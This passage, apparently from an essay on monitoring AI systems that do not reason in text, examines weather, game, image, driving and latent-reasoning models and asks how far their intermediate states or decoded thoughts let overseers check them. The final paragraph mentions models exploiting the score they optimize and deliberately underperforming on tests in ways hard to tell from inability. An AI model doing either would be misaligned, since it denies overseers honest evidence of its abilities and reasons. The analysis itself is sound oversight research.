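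*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives another way to see this limit. It emphasises the information that a trace Z and an output O share beyond what the prompt X provides, written I(Z;O|X). For GraphCast this quantity is zero, because the starting data (X) determine both Z and O. A perfect monitor could work out all 40 states from those data, in effect by running GraphCast itself. Real overseers do learn from the maps, but what they learn is the forecast itself.

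A trace can therefore meet the four premises fairly well and still lack a record of the options and reasons the model considered, which is what makes a chain of thought so useful. Rollouts come closer to such a record when a system uses them to choose an action. *A Concrete Roadmap* cites AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, as an example of a system with no text to monitor. AlphaZero does search through possible moves before it plays, so a chess player could follow the lines it examined most and see which replies made it reject a move. The player still couldn't see why the network rated one position above another, because the network produces each rating in a single pass.

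### Partly formed images and trajectories

The image generator Stable Diffusion also builds on its own intermediate results, using each partly formed image as the input to the next denoising step. The final image therefore depends on these intermediate images, and the generator can't normally skip them, although developers can train versions that use fewer steps and leave fewer intermediate images to inspect.

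Stable Diffusion's partly formed images are harder to read than weather maps. Early in the process, the oracle for Stable Diffusion could extract many details from the activations that a vision model couldn't find in the partly formed image, so these images omit much of what the generator has already computed. They are also rougher versions of the final picture rather than steps in an argument. An overseer can see that the scene will contain a red door before the door is sharp, but not why the generator made it red.

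The same applies to the Alpamayo driving models, whose action module turns noise into a trajectory. An overseer could watch a vague path become a definite one and might notice early that it leads towards a pedestrian. The overseer could also rerun the module from different noise to see what other paths it might have produced. Neither method would show whether the model had mistaken the pedestrian for a signpost.

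### Latent reasoning decoded into text

A model could also reason in numbers and have its reasoning translated into words afterwards. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lapras*, did this with language models that answer questions about sensor data, such as heart recordings, sleep measurements and aircraft engine readings. After reading the question and the data, the model computes a list of numbers called a continuous thought. A small network converts this list into the format of an input word and feeds it back into the model. The model repeats this six times, then writes only the answer.

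Chen and colleagues designed Lapras because putting a signal into words can lose information. In one example, a model that reasoned in text described a temporary rise in a temperature series as a sustained one, and wrongly recommended switching on a city's emergency generators. Across four models and five tasks, Lapras scored an average of 5.5 points higher on F1 than written reasoning. The largest average gain for any one model was from 57.7 to 68.5. Three of the four models had a lower average F1 with written reasoning than when they answered directly. Written reasoning was therefore not necessary for these tasks, and it made most of the models less accurate, which is a problem for an overseer who relies on reading it.

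Part of their evidence for lost information is weaker than it looks. They compared the model's own written reasoning with reference reasoning. By the end of the signal description, the reference text led to more accurate answers, with a gap of 22 percentage points on questions about real-world consequences and 17 on sleep stages. But the language model that wrote the reference texts had been given the correct answers, so its descriptions may have hinted at them.

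To recover an explanation, Chen and colleagues decoded the continuous thoughts into text with the model's ordinary output layer. In the cases they show, the text describes the overall signal, then particular segments, and ends with a conclusion. They suggest that people could use the text to audit the model's reasoning, but they didn't test whether it matches what the model used to reach its answer.

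There are good reasons to doubt that chain-of-thought monitoring has a counterpart for models that do not think in words. Training makes the model's activations match those of a version that reasons in text, but only at the first word of the answer, so no single thought has to correspond to a sentence. The two versions share their weights, so the layer that decodes the thoughts has also learned to write reference explanations for similar questions. It might produce a sensible explanation from its language prior rather than from the thoughts. In one example that Chen and colleagues examined closely, each thought spread its probability over the equivalent of about 22 equally likely words, but decoding keeps only the most likely word. They conclude that the thoughts are not simply a compressed version of the written reasoning, which makes decoded text that resembles written reasoning harder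 to trust.

The thoughts affect some answers. Using six thoughts instead of one raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.3% on the questions about consequences, but changed it by about one percentage point or less on heart recordings, sleep and physical activity. On those three tasks, a six-step explanation would mostly describe steps that made little difference.

The existing data would allow a better test. The questions about consequences come in pairs with the same wording but different signals and different correct answers. Researchers could swap the continuous thoughts within a pair to see whether the answer follows the thoughts or the signal, which the model can still read when it answers. They could then alter a thought until its decoded text changed from "temporary" to "sustained", and check whether the answer changed to match.

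### Whether forecasters need explanations

A forecaster could reasonably object that none of this is necessary. A weather model that issues a forecast every six hours makes 1,460 a year, and observations eventually test each one at thousands of places. If the model predicts storm tracks accurately, it matters little whether it uses the ridge or the calendar to do so. Software can also check immediately whether a forecast obeys physical laws, such as the balance between wind and pressure around a storm. An unproven explanation from a language model might add nothing to those checks except a reason to trust a bad forecast.

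This argument is convincing for everyday weather, because scores measure what users care about and a model can't improve them with fluent prose. Scores are much less informative about rare events. Suppose a model correctly forecast seven out of seven record-breaking storms. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁷, which falls to 5% only when p is about 35%. The record would therefore be compatible with failure in a third of such storms. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 storms without a failure, or about 60 years at five storms a year.

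Explanations don't remove this problem, because an explanation method that is reliable on ordinary storms could also fail on extreme ones. But researchers can intervene on a model as often as they like, including on simulated storms, and might find that the model relies on a pattern that wouldn't hold in an extreme case.

Scores can also arrive too late. A ten-day forecast can't be checked against observations until ten days have passed, and by then a city has already decided whether to evacuate. In other fields, the outcome may never be known. The reference data may also be wrong, as the reanalysis archive was about the strength of intense cyclones. Physical checks can be run immediately, but a forecast can obey the laws of physics and still be wrong. The version of Hurricane Ida that MacMillan and Ouellette deliberately made too strong would have passed a check of the balance between wind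 and pressure.

The objection is weakest for models that choose actions. A good result can come from a bad reason, as when a car stops for a pedestrian because it has learned to stop at that particular crossing. Observers also see only the result of the action the model took, not what other actions would have led to. And if the model is optimizing for a score, that score is the measure it is most likely to exploit. OpenAI makes a similar point about deliberate underperformance in tests, which is hard to distinguish from inability by looking at actions alone. Outcome checks can provide most of the oversight for GraphCast, but overseeing a driving model or robot requires some evidence about its reasons, and its written rationales don't yet provide it reliably.
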